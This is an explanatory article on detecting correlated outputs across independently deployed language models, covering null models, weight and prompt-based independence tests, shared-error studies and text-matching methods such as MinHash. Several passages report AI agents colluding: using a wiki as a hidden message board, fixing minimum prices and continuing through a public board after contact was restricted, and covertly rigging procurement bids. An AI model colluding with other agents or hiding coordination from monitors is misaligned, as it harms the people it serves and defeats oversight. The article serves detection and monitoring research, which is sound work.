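# Detecting Correlated Outputs Across Independently Deployed Language Models in Real Time

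## What the detector looks for and what independence means

A language model is a program that writes text or chooses actions by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Different companies run many of these models at the same time, and most are not meant to be connected. Detecting correlated outputs means comparing what the models produce, and when, to see whether several of them do the same thing at nearly the same time more often than unconnected models would.

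Suppose five companies each run a travel assistant. Within ten seconds, four of them recommend the same small town, which guidebooks barely mention, to users who do not know each other and asked different questions about weekend trips. Does this agreement need explaining?

Each assistant is a *deployment*, meaning one running installation of a model with its own operator, instructions and users. Its *output stream* is the time-stamped sequence of texts or actions it produces. Two outputs *match* if they count as the same under a stated rule. Here, the rule could be that both recommend the same town, whatever else they contain. Two matching outputs from different deployments within a set time are a *coincidence*, and matching outputs from at least k different deployments within one time window are a *cluster*. The four recommendations are a cluster with k = 4 and a window of ten seconds.

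Whether the cluster is surprising depends on a *null model*, an explicit description of how the outputs would look if the deployments were unconnected. In a deliberately crude null model, each assistant recommends one town per window, chosen from 1,000 equally likely towns independently of the others. At least two of the five assistants will then agree in about one window in a hundred, or 86 times a day. Four or more will agree in about five windows in a billion. This second probability is the cluster's *p-value*, the probability under the null model of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the assistants are unconnected. A year has about 3.15 million windows, so a detector that reacts to every cluster of four or more would go off by chance about once in 63 years. The detector's *false alarm rate* is the number of such alarms per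 unit of time when the null model is true.

These numbers are reliable only if the null model is accurate. If all five assistants have the same favourite town, and each names it in one answer out of twenty, clusters of four appear about once every four days even though the assistants have no contact with each other.

### What "independent" can mean

People call two models independent in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

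One sense of independence concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were drawn independently. It treats that draw as the only random element and everything else about training, including the data, as fixed. Two models with independent starting weights therefore count as independent even if they learned from identical data, or if one learned by imitating the other's outputs, a procedure called distillation.

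Their test relies on a symmetry. The hidden units inside a network layer have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Under ordinary training a shuffled starting point would simply have led to the shuffled final model, so a tester can make many equally plausible copies of a model without training anything. The tester then asks whether the real weights resemble those of the other model more closely than the shuffled copies do. If the two models are unrelated, the original has no reason to rank first among its copies, and its rank gives a p-value. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 openly available models, the tests picked out all 69 related pairs. Zhu and colleagues also trained twin models on the same data with different starting weights and a different order of the data, and the tests did not link them. (One of the sixteen values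 they report fell to 0.027, about what chance would produce in sixteen tries.)

A side result of the same work matters more to anyone who sees only outputs, because it shows that output similarity is a poor guide to lineage. CodeLlama was made by further training Llama 2, yet its predictions of the next word fragment differed from Llama 2's more than those of two separately trained models did.

The weight tests also require access to the weights, which most commercial providers keep private. In *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by using crafted prompts. They ask a reference model to pick a random letter and search for strings of text that, when placed before the request, push it towards a designated letter without pushing an unrelated model the same way. They then give the same prompts to the model under test.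 An unrelated model should pick the designated letter about once in 26 tries, so a hundred strings should yield about four hits, and the binomial distribution gives the p-value of any excess. Using only text from the tested model, the method recognised every fine-tuned language model they made from their reference models, though the evidence was modest in the weakest case (p = 0.012). An operator could use the method to sort deployments into families beforehand, but not to monitor them passively, because someone has to send the prompts.

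Independence can also mean separate operation, which is the usual meaning of "independently deployed". Different companies run the models on different servers, and no messages pass between them. The models may still have the same weights, because two companies can build their assistants on the same model.

What the detector needs is statistical independence of the outputs once one knows the prompts. Write u and v for what two deployments read, and x and y for what they produce. Their outputs are independent in this sense if

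$$P(x, y \mid u, v) = P_1(x \mid u)\,P_2(y \mid v),$$

so that, given what both have read, learning the output of one does not help in predicting the output of the other.

Models with separate weights that are run separately can still produce correlated outputs if the analysis ignores the prompts. Suppose two of the travel assistants each ordinarily name the small town in one answer out of 1,000. In one window out of a hundred, just after a television programme about the town, users ask about it and half of all answers name it. Over the whole period, each assistant names the town in about 0.6% of windows, so unrelated outputs would coincide on it in about one window in 28,000. They actually coincide in one in 400, seventy times as often. The excess disappears when the windows after the programme are analysed separately from the ordinary ones.

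Two complications follow from the formula. If one agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) reads a message from another, that message becomes part of its prompt, and an analyst who conditions on everything it read will explain the communication away. The prompts to hold fixed are those that come from outside the group. The other complication is that the equation can hold exactly while matches are still common. When the match rule is strict equality, the *match probability*, the chance that two outputs from unconnected deployments match, is

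$$\sum_x P_1(x \mid u)\,P_2(x \mid v),$$

which is large whenever both models lean towards the same answers. The favourite town was a case of this. Shared training raises the match probability without linking the deployments at all, and a baseline that leaves it out will make unconnected models look connected.

### Explanations for a cluster

The four recommendations could match by chance. They could follow from a shared prompt or event, such as a question that thousands of people copied from one website, or the television programme. Shared training could make each model favour the town on its own. The deployments could be communicating, or one party could be directing them, such as an advertiser who has planted the same instruction in all four. Shared prompts, events and training are *common causes*, which affect each deployment separately. Communication and direction are forms of *coordination*.

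Communication need not look like conversation. Agents on a web research task in 2026 used a small German-language wiki as a message board, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, but *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) cites an experiment in which pricing programs reached collusive strategies through repeated interaction, with no channel between them. *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (Infobae, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which selling agents with a private channel quickly agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters restricted that contact, the agents went on coordinating through a public board and matched prices to the cent. However, they all had the same wholesale costs, which also push prices together, so someone who saw only the equal prices could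 not have told whether they resulted from agreement or from equal costs.

A count of coincidences can rule out only one of the explanations, chance. A tiny p-value is evidence that the null model is wrong somewhere, but a shared influence such as a television programme can produce the same value as a conspiracy. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) makes a similar point about research on social media accounts. The usual procedures for grouping accounts return a group even when every account acts on its own, so a group is evidence of coordination only if chance and expected habits cannot explain it. The paper cites a study in which the statistical evidence for coordination between states disappeared once the researchers added ordinary accounts for comparison.

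Groups that only resemble colluders are common, so *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes them in its tests of collusion monitors. They include agents who coordinate honestly in a private channel, agents who are told to collude but refuse, agents who openly state a preference, and groups in which costs openly push the agents towards the same choice.

Which explanations for correlated outputs count as a nuisance depends on why someone is monitoring them. Someone worried about joint failure also wants to detect common causes, because four medical assistants that give the same wrong dose can harm patients even if the assistants never communicated. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks of single agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes". Infobae reports from the same research that agents with the same model and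 context tended to repeat the same actions, which can turn one error into a failure of the whole system.

A separate concern is manipulation, where one adversary could run thousands of artificial personas that appear to agree spontaneously, as *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes. To detect this, the detector has to rule out the innocent explanation that the outputs agree because they respond to the same news event. It is uncertain how much of this manipulation is already happening. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed".

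Another concern is collusion between agents that work for different owners, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats as a class of failure alongside miscoordination and conflict. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where supplier agents from competing firms secretly agree on who wins each round and at what price, while each bid looks defensible on its own. One agent bids low and the rest bid high, so a detector that looks for similar outputs will miss them unless its rule counts such complementary bids as a match or the agents' phrasing or timing reveals the collusion.

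### The stages of a detector

A detector for the travel assistants would work through six stages.

1. **Collect.** It gathers the output streams, with a deployment label and a time on each output. The clocks have to agree to well within the window: an error of eight seconds ruins a ten-second window.
2. **Match.** It applies the rule to pairs of outputs. "Same town" is easy to state, but most text offers nothing so crisp.
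3. **Count.** It finds coincidences and clusters, counting different deployments and not outputs. One assistant that repeats the town fifty times adds one to the cluster.
4. **Compare.** It sets the count against the *baseline*, the number of coincidences or clusters expected under the null model.
5. **Raise an alarm.** It does so when the excess passes a threshold chosen for a tolerable false alarm rate. The monitor in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* keeps a running score, goes off the first time the score exceeds a fixed value, and names the agents it suspects.
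6. **Investigate.** People, perhaps with other tools, now sort out the explanations that the count left open.

An investigator needs other kinds of evidence. If the prompts are available, the investigator can give them to fresh copies of the models that have no contact with anything else. If the copies name the same town, the prompts and the training are enough to produce the answer. If their answers differ, communication or direction becomes more likely, and the investigator turns to network logs, instructions and account records. Reading the transcripts may not settle the question. In one set of 229 collusive episodes that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) examines, the agents stated their coordination in only two.

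### What "real time" means, and whether anyone does it

"Real time" here means that the delay from event to alarm has a stated upper bound, where the event is the moment the k-th matching output completes the cluster. If operators send their logs once a minute, the detector counts every ten seconds and the calculation takes two seconds, the alarm can come up to 72 seconds after the event (60 + 10 + 2). Whether that is fast enough depends on the harm, since agents can trade a great deal in 72 seconds, while a slow propaganda campaign can barely begin. Some detectors wait for evidence to build up over several clusters, so their total delay can't be fixed in advance and one can state only its average.

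By this definition, Murtuza's statistical work on the wiki logs is not real-time detection, because it began after the episode had ended. Ghanem's proposed detector would analyze logged traces outside the agents' execution path, so it would not slow the agents down. However, this design does not by itself limit how late an alarm is raised.

Four searches in autumn 2026, two of preprints, one of the web and one of the news, found no published detector that continuously compares the outputs of deployments across providers. A company or government agency could operate one without publishing it. The searches did find parts of such a system. Salesforce's *Detecting OpenAI AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* describes a live dashboard that covers several providers, but it tracks the health of their services rather than the similarity of their answers.

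Ghanem's design is the closest in aim, since it assumes several operators who cannot inspect one another's models, but its results are labelled as placeholders for measurements still to come. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports that, on each model tested, the best method separated colluding from honest runs almost perfectly in a task designed to hide collusion from anyone reading the transcripts. However, the method requires access to the models' internal activations, which a company does not have for a competitor's model. Schroeder and colleagues propose always-on detectors that scan live platform traffic for anomalous coordination, and an "AI Influence Observatory" to pool the evidence.

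## How alike unconnected models already are

In the crude null model, each travel assistant chose among 1,000 equally likely towns. Real models' answers vary far less, and how much less determines how many matches a detector should expect from unconnected deployments. Researchers have measured this on multiple-choice questions, where matches are obvious, and on open-ended requests, where identifying them takes more judgement. In both settings, the first comparisons used a baseline level of agreement that almost any two competent models would exceed. With stricter baselines, the excess agreement is smaller but usually not zero.

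### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They studied more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. On a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

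When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a third. On HuggingFace the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random picking. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate, so the agreement was not limited to a few related models. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, although human ratings are themselves subjective.

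In the study's regression, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only dataset that recorded it consistently. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. There, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%.

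These factors explain between a third and three fifths of the variation between pairs, so a pair's agreement can differ greatly from what they predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A detector that used one match probability for all pairs of models from different companies would flag this pair constantly.

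The effects of similarity between pairs of models also add up quickly in larger groups. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. This doesn't imply contact between the firms, because some will have picked the same model and some resumes are weak by anyone's standard. Still, a null model that assumes 20 independent screeners would underestimate unanimous rejections by a factor of about sixty.

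### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Looking only at shared errors throws away much of the data. It also ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called *CAPA* (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses every question and the probability each model gives to every option. The observed agreement over N questions is

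$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \sum_o p_1(o \mid q)\,p_2(o \mid q),$$

where o runs over the options of question q. This is the match probability from the previous section, averaged over the questions.

CAPA compares it with the agreement expected from two models that are equally accurate but otherwise unconnected. Write $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average probability that each model puts on the correct option, and $n_q$ for the number of options. Then

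$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_q \frac{1}{n_q-1}, \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The first term of the expected agreement covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as their accuracies predict, and 1 when they always agree.

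If two models answer four-option questions with complete confidence, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.58. If they are both right on 65% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, they agree on 75%, and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. The raw figure of 75% overstates how alike the models are, because most of it comes from their accuracy on the test.

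### How difficult questions create apparent dependence

The expected agreement in CAPA still rests on two assumptions that real tests violate. One is that models that err are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Suppose that on one question, 80% of the models that err choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unconnected models that both err will then agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is about double the rate if they picked wrong options at random and slightly above the Helm average. A test full of such questions could produce Kim and colleagues' headline figure even if no two models were specially related.

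The other assumption is that a model's average accuracy applies to every question. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Two models each put 95% probability on the correct option of an easy question and 35% on that of a hard one, and spread the remainder evenly over the three wrong options. Their average accuracy is 65%, which gives an expected agreement of 46.3%. They actually agree 90.3% of the time on easy questions and 26.3% on hard ones, or 58.3% overall, so CAPA is 0.22. It is exactly 0 when calculated on either kind of question alone. Mixing the two kinds creates the apparent dependence, just as the television programme did with the travel assistants.

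How much of the measured likeness is of this sort? Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper that has not gone through peer review, tried to answer this with existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model i answers question q correctly is

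$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_q(\theta_i-b_q)}}.$$

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, b_q is the difficulty of the question, and a_q is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because the equation accounts for difficulty, we can use it to test whether two models still fail together more often than it predicts. Across pairs of models, the median correlation between their residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results, was −0.018, which is practically zero.

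The 0.498 and −0.018 are different quantities, so the gap between them is not a drop in agreement. CAPA, as Goel and colleagues define it, compares the models' answers, while the residual correlation compares only whether each model succeeded or failed. Two models might fail together no more often than difficulty predicts and still give the same wrong answer each time they do, so Zinner's result does not explain away the 60% on Helm. A detector that matches content would detect those identical answers, so it needs a baseline for them.

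The fit estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If shared training data gave every model the same misconception, the affected questions would count as hard, and the adjustment would remove the agreement that the misconception caused. A residual near zero therefore means that the typical pair is not much more alike than the whole population of models, even if that population has little variety. This is mostly good for a detector, because similarity shared by all unconnected models belongs in the baseline, whatever its cause.

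In the retrospective data, only 3,253 of 77,815 possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare, and outsiders cannot reproduce all the analyses from the published files. In a separate study, Zinner gave the same 1,500 new questions to ten *endpoints*, meaning models as customers reach them through a provider's service. A small positive dependence between model families remained after the adjustment, at 0.068 with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093.

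When Zinner grouped models by how they failed, the groups were almost unrelated to who had developed the models. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance, the match between the groups and developer names was 0.012 in the old data and −0.071 in the new. Kim and colleagues did find that company had a modest effect on which wrong answer a model gave. Neither result supports using the provider's name as a substitute for measuring how alike models are.

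The models' input can matter more than any of this. In one of Zinner's stress tests, a severe conflict between instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. The test was deliberately harsh, so we can infer little from the figure about ordinary use, but it gives an idea of how strongly a shared input can synchronise models that ordinarily fail almost independently.

### Using the other models as the baseline

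Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address the problem of tempting wrong answers more directly. They had 38 models (703 pairs) answer each question in ten benchmark sets five times. To judge whether a pair agreed suspiciously often, they estimated a baseline from how often the other 36 models agreed.

Their raw measure takes all the pairings of answers in which at least one of the two models is wrong, and finds the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two models' error rates and $h$ for the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn from the other models, are identical. The expected share is

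$$\text{expected} = h \times \frac{e_1 e_2}{1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)}.$$

The fraction is the chance that both models err, given that at least one does. They then rescale the excess in the same way as CAPA does:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}.$$

Suppose two models err on 40% and 30% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 12% of pairings and at least one is wrong in 58%, so the fraction is 0.207. Random picking among three wrong options would give an expected share of 0.069. If the other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, the expected share rises to 0.103. An observed share of 0.20 then gives κ = 0.11, where random picking would have given 0.14. The change is modest here and would be much larger on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. (If the error rates are averages over a whole benchmark, questions that are hard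 for everyone can still push κ up, so this correction does not replace an adjustment for difficulty.)

An operator can apply this idea to detection without deciding in advance what makes an answer popular. If four travel assistants name the same town, the operator can check how often other assistants name it in reply to similar questions. The method's weakness is that it assumes the other models are unconnected too. If 10 of the 38 models were linked, then for any linked pair the other 36 would include eight linked models, and 28 of the 630 pairs in the baseline (4%) would themselves be linked. If 20 of the 38 were linked, the figure would be 153 of 630, or 24%, and the baseline would start to include the correlation the detector is meant to find. The method therefore suits cases where a few models in a large population are linked, and works badly when most of them are.

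### Open-ended answers

Most deployments write text rather than choose among four options. The best-known measurement of how alike such text is comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers, such as a request for a motto or a short story, and chose 100 of them for close study. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that favour variety. The researchers turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the similarity of pairs, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. (How such scores work, and where they mislead, belongs to the next section.)

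Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same nine-word motto. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models from different developers converge on the same ideas.

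The random pairs are a poor standard, however, because most of them answer different requests. A pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on oxygen. Compared with such pairs, even two people's answers to the same request would look alike if both kept to the subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) reanalysed the responses of 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and asked how similar two answers to the *same* request are when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief.

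They separated the ideas in two ways. The first method grouped the answers by their similarity scores. It covers 50 requests but is somewhat circular, because the same scores define the groups and measure the distance between them. In the second, a language model read the answers to 15 requests and labeled each with one core idea. By either method, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7. The share of these pairs above 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as a sign of convergence, was 20% by labels and 32% by grouping. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at similar length.

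Some excess similarity remains. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61.2% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 times the rate for different ideas under the grouping and 3.1 times the rate under the labels. But those pairs were repeated answers by the same model, produced with a special sampling method. They are evidence about two deployments of one model and don't show how large the excess would be for two different models, which is the figure most needed for a detector that monitors several providers.

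Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. In a revised version of their paper, they concede the central point by describing the random-pair figure as not a matched baseline. But they do not cite Schaeffer and colleagues, and they may have made the change for another reason.

A detector compares models with models, so the part of the dispute about human answers does not matter here. *Artificial Hivemind* is about whether models will narrow human creativity, which depends on how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. They abandoned a small attempt of their own because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. On other creative tasks, Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're different, we're the same*, found that models resemble one another much more than people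 resemble one another. A detector needs the match probability, and the reanalysis supplies some of the best evidence on that.

### Match probability changes with the topic

*Artificial Hivemind* used the request for a metaphor about time as its main example and described the answers as forming two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found almost no second cluster. Of the 2,150 answers from the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. The answers are therefore less neatly divided than the first paper claimed, but they still match often. If two answers count as a match when both compare time to a river, a randomly drawn pair matches about 81% of the time in the older collection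 and 65% in the newer one.

Time was among the least varied of twelve topics. For four of those topics, the table shows the share of answers that expressed the most common idea, which Schaeffer and colleagues measured in samples of 100 answers from the 15 models. The other two columns are calculated from that share by multiplication, assuming the answers are independent draws from the pool.

| Topic of the metaphor | Share with the most common idea | Two answers both express it | Four answers all express it |
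|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 51% | 26% |
| Time | 68% | 46% | 21% |
| Love | 41% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Nature | 23% | 5.3% | 0.28% |

Four unconnected assistants asked for a metaphor about change would all give the same idea about a quarter of the time. If asked for one about nature, they would all match only about once in 360 attempts. An operator who used a single match probability averaged over all topics would get many false alarms for metaphors about change and miss a real excess of matches for metaphors about nature.

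Two groups of assistants can have the same chance of a pair matching but very different chances of a larger cluster. If assistants choose evenly among 100 towns, two of them match 1% of the time and a given four match once in a million. If each assistant instead names the same favourite town 10% of the time and otherwise almost never repeats anyone, two still match 1% of the time, but four match once in 10,000. An operator who wants to interpret clusters therefore has to record how often each answer occurs, as well as how often pairs agree.

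### What a detector should measure

The match probability should therefore be measured on the same or comparable prompts, separately for each topic and each pair of models, and again whenever a model changes.

How similar two answers are depends mostly on whether their prompts are comparable. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues used, only about 0.05% of answer pairs from different requests exceed a similarity of 0.8. For pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, the figure is 20% to 32%. If everyone asked about the same news, a baseline built from randomly paired traffic would therefore understate the share of such pairs by a factor of at least 400. The prompts do not have to be identical, which helps because users rarely phrase requests the same way. Jiang and colleagues had a model paraphrase 30 requests and found an average similarity of 0.781 between answers to an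 original and answers to its paraphrases, compared with 0.821 between answers to the same wording.

Measuring each pair on the topic in question matters because similarity on one task is a weak predictor of similarity on another. Tieman and Markou tested this by comparing the models' answers to open-ended requests and then checking which pairs shared errors on the ten benchmarks. After controlling for the models' accuracy, similarity of meaning did not predict shared errors, with a correlation of −0.019 and an interval that included zero. They also measured how differently the texts were put together, based on how well a file-compression program can use one text to shorten another. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.216 after also controlling for similarity of meaning, and the direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Average κ was 0.167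 among the pairs closest on this measure and 0.086 among those furthest apart. This measure is useful for choosing models that are unlikely to fail together, but it is far too weak to supply the baseline for a particular pair.

The measurement should also cover the deployment as it runs, including the operator's instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% among the answers they could classify. Two answers would then share that idea about 12% of the time instead of 23%. An operator can thus roughly halve an assistant's match probability by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model.

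Updates to the model are harder to keep up with, because the provider decides when they happen. Two of the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used became unavailable from their providers before the team could finish a follow-up check. An operator also can't assume that a new version will resemble its predecessor, as CodeLlama and Llama 2 showed. The average similarity across many models may be steadier. Repeated answers from the newer models had a mean similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported for the older ones. But Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their errors. This suggests that a baseline measured on last year's models will be too low for their more capable successors, and that a detector that keeps using it will raise more false alarms with every upgrade.

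## Deciding when two outputs match

Counting coincidences requires deciding whether each pair of outputs matches, which is rarely clear from the text. Two assistants can recommend the same town in completely different words, and their wording can be nearly identical even when they recommend different towns. A match rule has to ignore some differences, such as punctuation or phrasing, and keep those that matter, such as which town is recommended.

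Each of the five usual methods reduces the text of a single output to something smaller. The slow work therefore happens once per output, and comparing two outputs is fast.

| Method | What it stores for each output | Cost of comparing two outputs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | One number that depends on every character | One equality test | Misses texts that differ by a single character |
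| MinHash | 100 to 200 numbers sampled from the text's word sequences | One pass through two short lists | Misses paraphrases |
| SimHash | 64 bits that summarise the text's words | Counting the bits that differ | Misses paraphrases, matches shared boilerplate |
| Embedding | Several hundred numbers that represent meaning | One multiplication per number | Matches different ideas about the same subject |
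| Label | A category that a language model picks | One equality test | Categories that are too broad or too narrow |

### Exact hashing

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number, so a detector can find them by looking up the number in a table. With a cryptographic hash function, changing a single byte of the text gives a completely different number (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007, *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*). The detector can ignore capitalization and punctuation, but one different word still prevents a match.

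Exact hashing is a poor test of likeness even between copies of one model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes giving a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. At that setting, the model should always have picked the likeliest next token (word fragment) and written the same answer every time. Instead, it wrote 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore match exactly only about 2% to 7% of the time, depending on how the other 922 runs were divided among the other 79 texts.

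The texts were much more alike than this suggests. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The differences came from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

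When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for its own serving software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change the answers. Most operators have little reason to accept slower software for identical wording, so a detector should assume that copies of a model will phrase things differently.

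### Shingles and MinHash

A more tolerant rule compares short runs of consecutive words, which Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, calls *shingles*. The *resemblance* of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Take two short sentences:

- A: Visit the old harbour town this spring
- B: Visit the old harbour town in spring

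Each has six two-word shingles. They share four, and eight different shingles appear altogether, so their resemblance is 4/8, or 0.5.

*MinHash* estimates this value without comparing the full sets. It puts all possible shingles in a random order and keeps, for each text, only the shingle that comes first. Each of the eight shingles is equally likely to come before the other seven. MinHash keeps the same shingle for both texts only when that first shingle is one of the four they share, so the chance of a match is 4/8, which is their resemblance. Repeating this with new random orders and taking the fraction of matches gives an estimate.

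| Shingle | Appears in | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit the | both | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| the old | both | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| old harbour | both | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| harbour town | both | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| town this | A | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| this spring | A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| town in | B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| in spring | B | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| **First in A** | | harbour town | town this | the old | this spring |
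| **First in B** | | harbour town | old harbour | the old | in spring |

The sentences keep the same shingle in two of the four orders, so the estimate is 0.5. It matches the true value by luck, and with only four orders, 0.25 or 0.75 would have been unsurprising. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.05. Broder uses a variant that keeps many shingles from a single order, and considers a sample of 100 shingles reasonable and 200 more than enough. Each text then takes up 300 to 800 bytes.

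A detector does not need the exact resemblance. As Broder, in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*, notes about web indexing, it is enough to know whether the value exceeds a threshold. *Locality-sensitive hashing* takes advantage of this by giving similar texts a high chance of landing in the same slot of a table. For instance, the detector can divide 100 MinHash values into 20 groups of five and treat two texts as candidates if they agree on all five values in at least one group. If their resemblance is r, this happens with probability

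$$1-(1-r^5)^{20}.$$

A stored text has a 99.96% chance of becoming a candidate match if its resemblance to the new text is 0.8, a 47% chance if it is 0.5, and a 0.6% chance if it is 0.2. The detector makes 20 table lookups for each new text, however many texts it has stored, and compares the new text in full only with the candidates.

Shingles measure shared wording, which can differ from shared meaning. Changing one word in the example halved the resemblance, and "A spring trip to the old port" shares only one shingle with either sentence. "You should buy these shares before Friday" and the same sentence with "not" added have a fairly high resemblance but give opposite advice. Longer shingles make the rule more sensitive to small edits, while single-word shingles ignore word order. Broder's *containment* measure, the share of a short text's shingles that also appear in a longer one, works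 better than resemblance when a short recommendation appears inside a long reply.

Two outputs can also each resemble a third without resembling each other. Broder gives the example of a paper whose consecutive versions are all roughly the same, although version 100 is far from version 1. A detector that builds clusters by linking matching pairs can therefore group outputs that have nothing in common. To avoid this, it can require every pair in a cluster to match, or every member to match one central output.

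### SimHash

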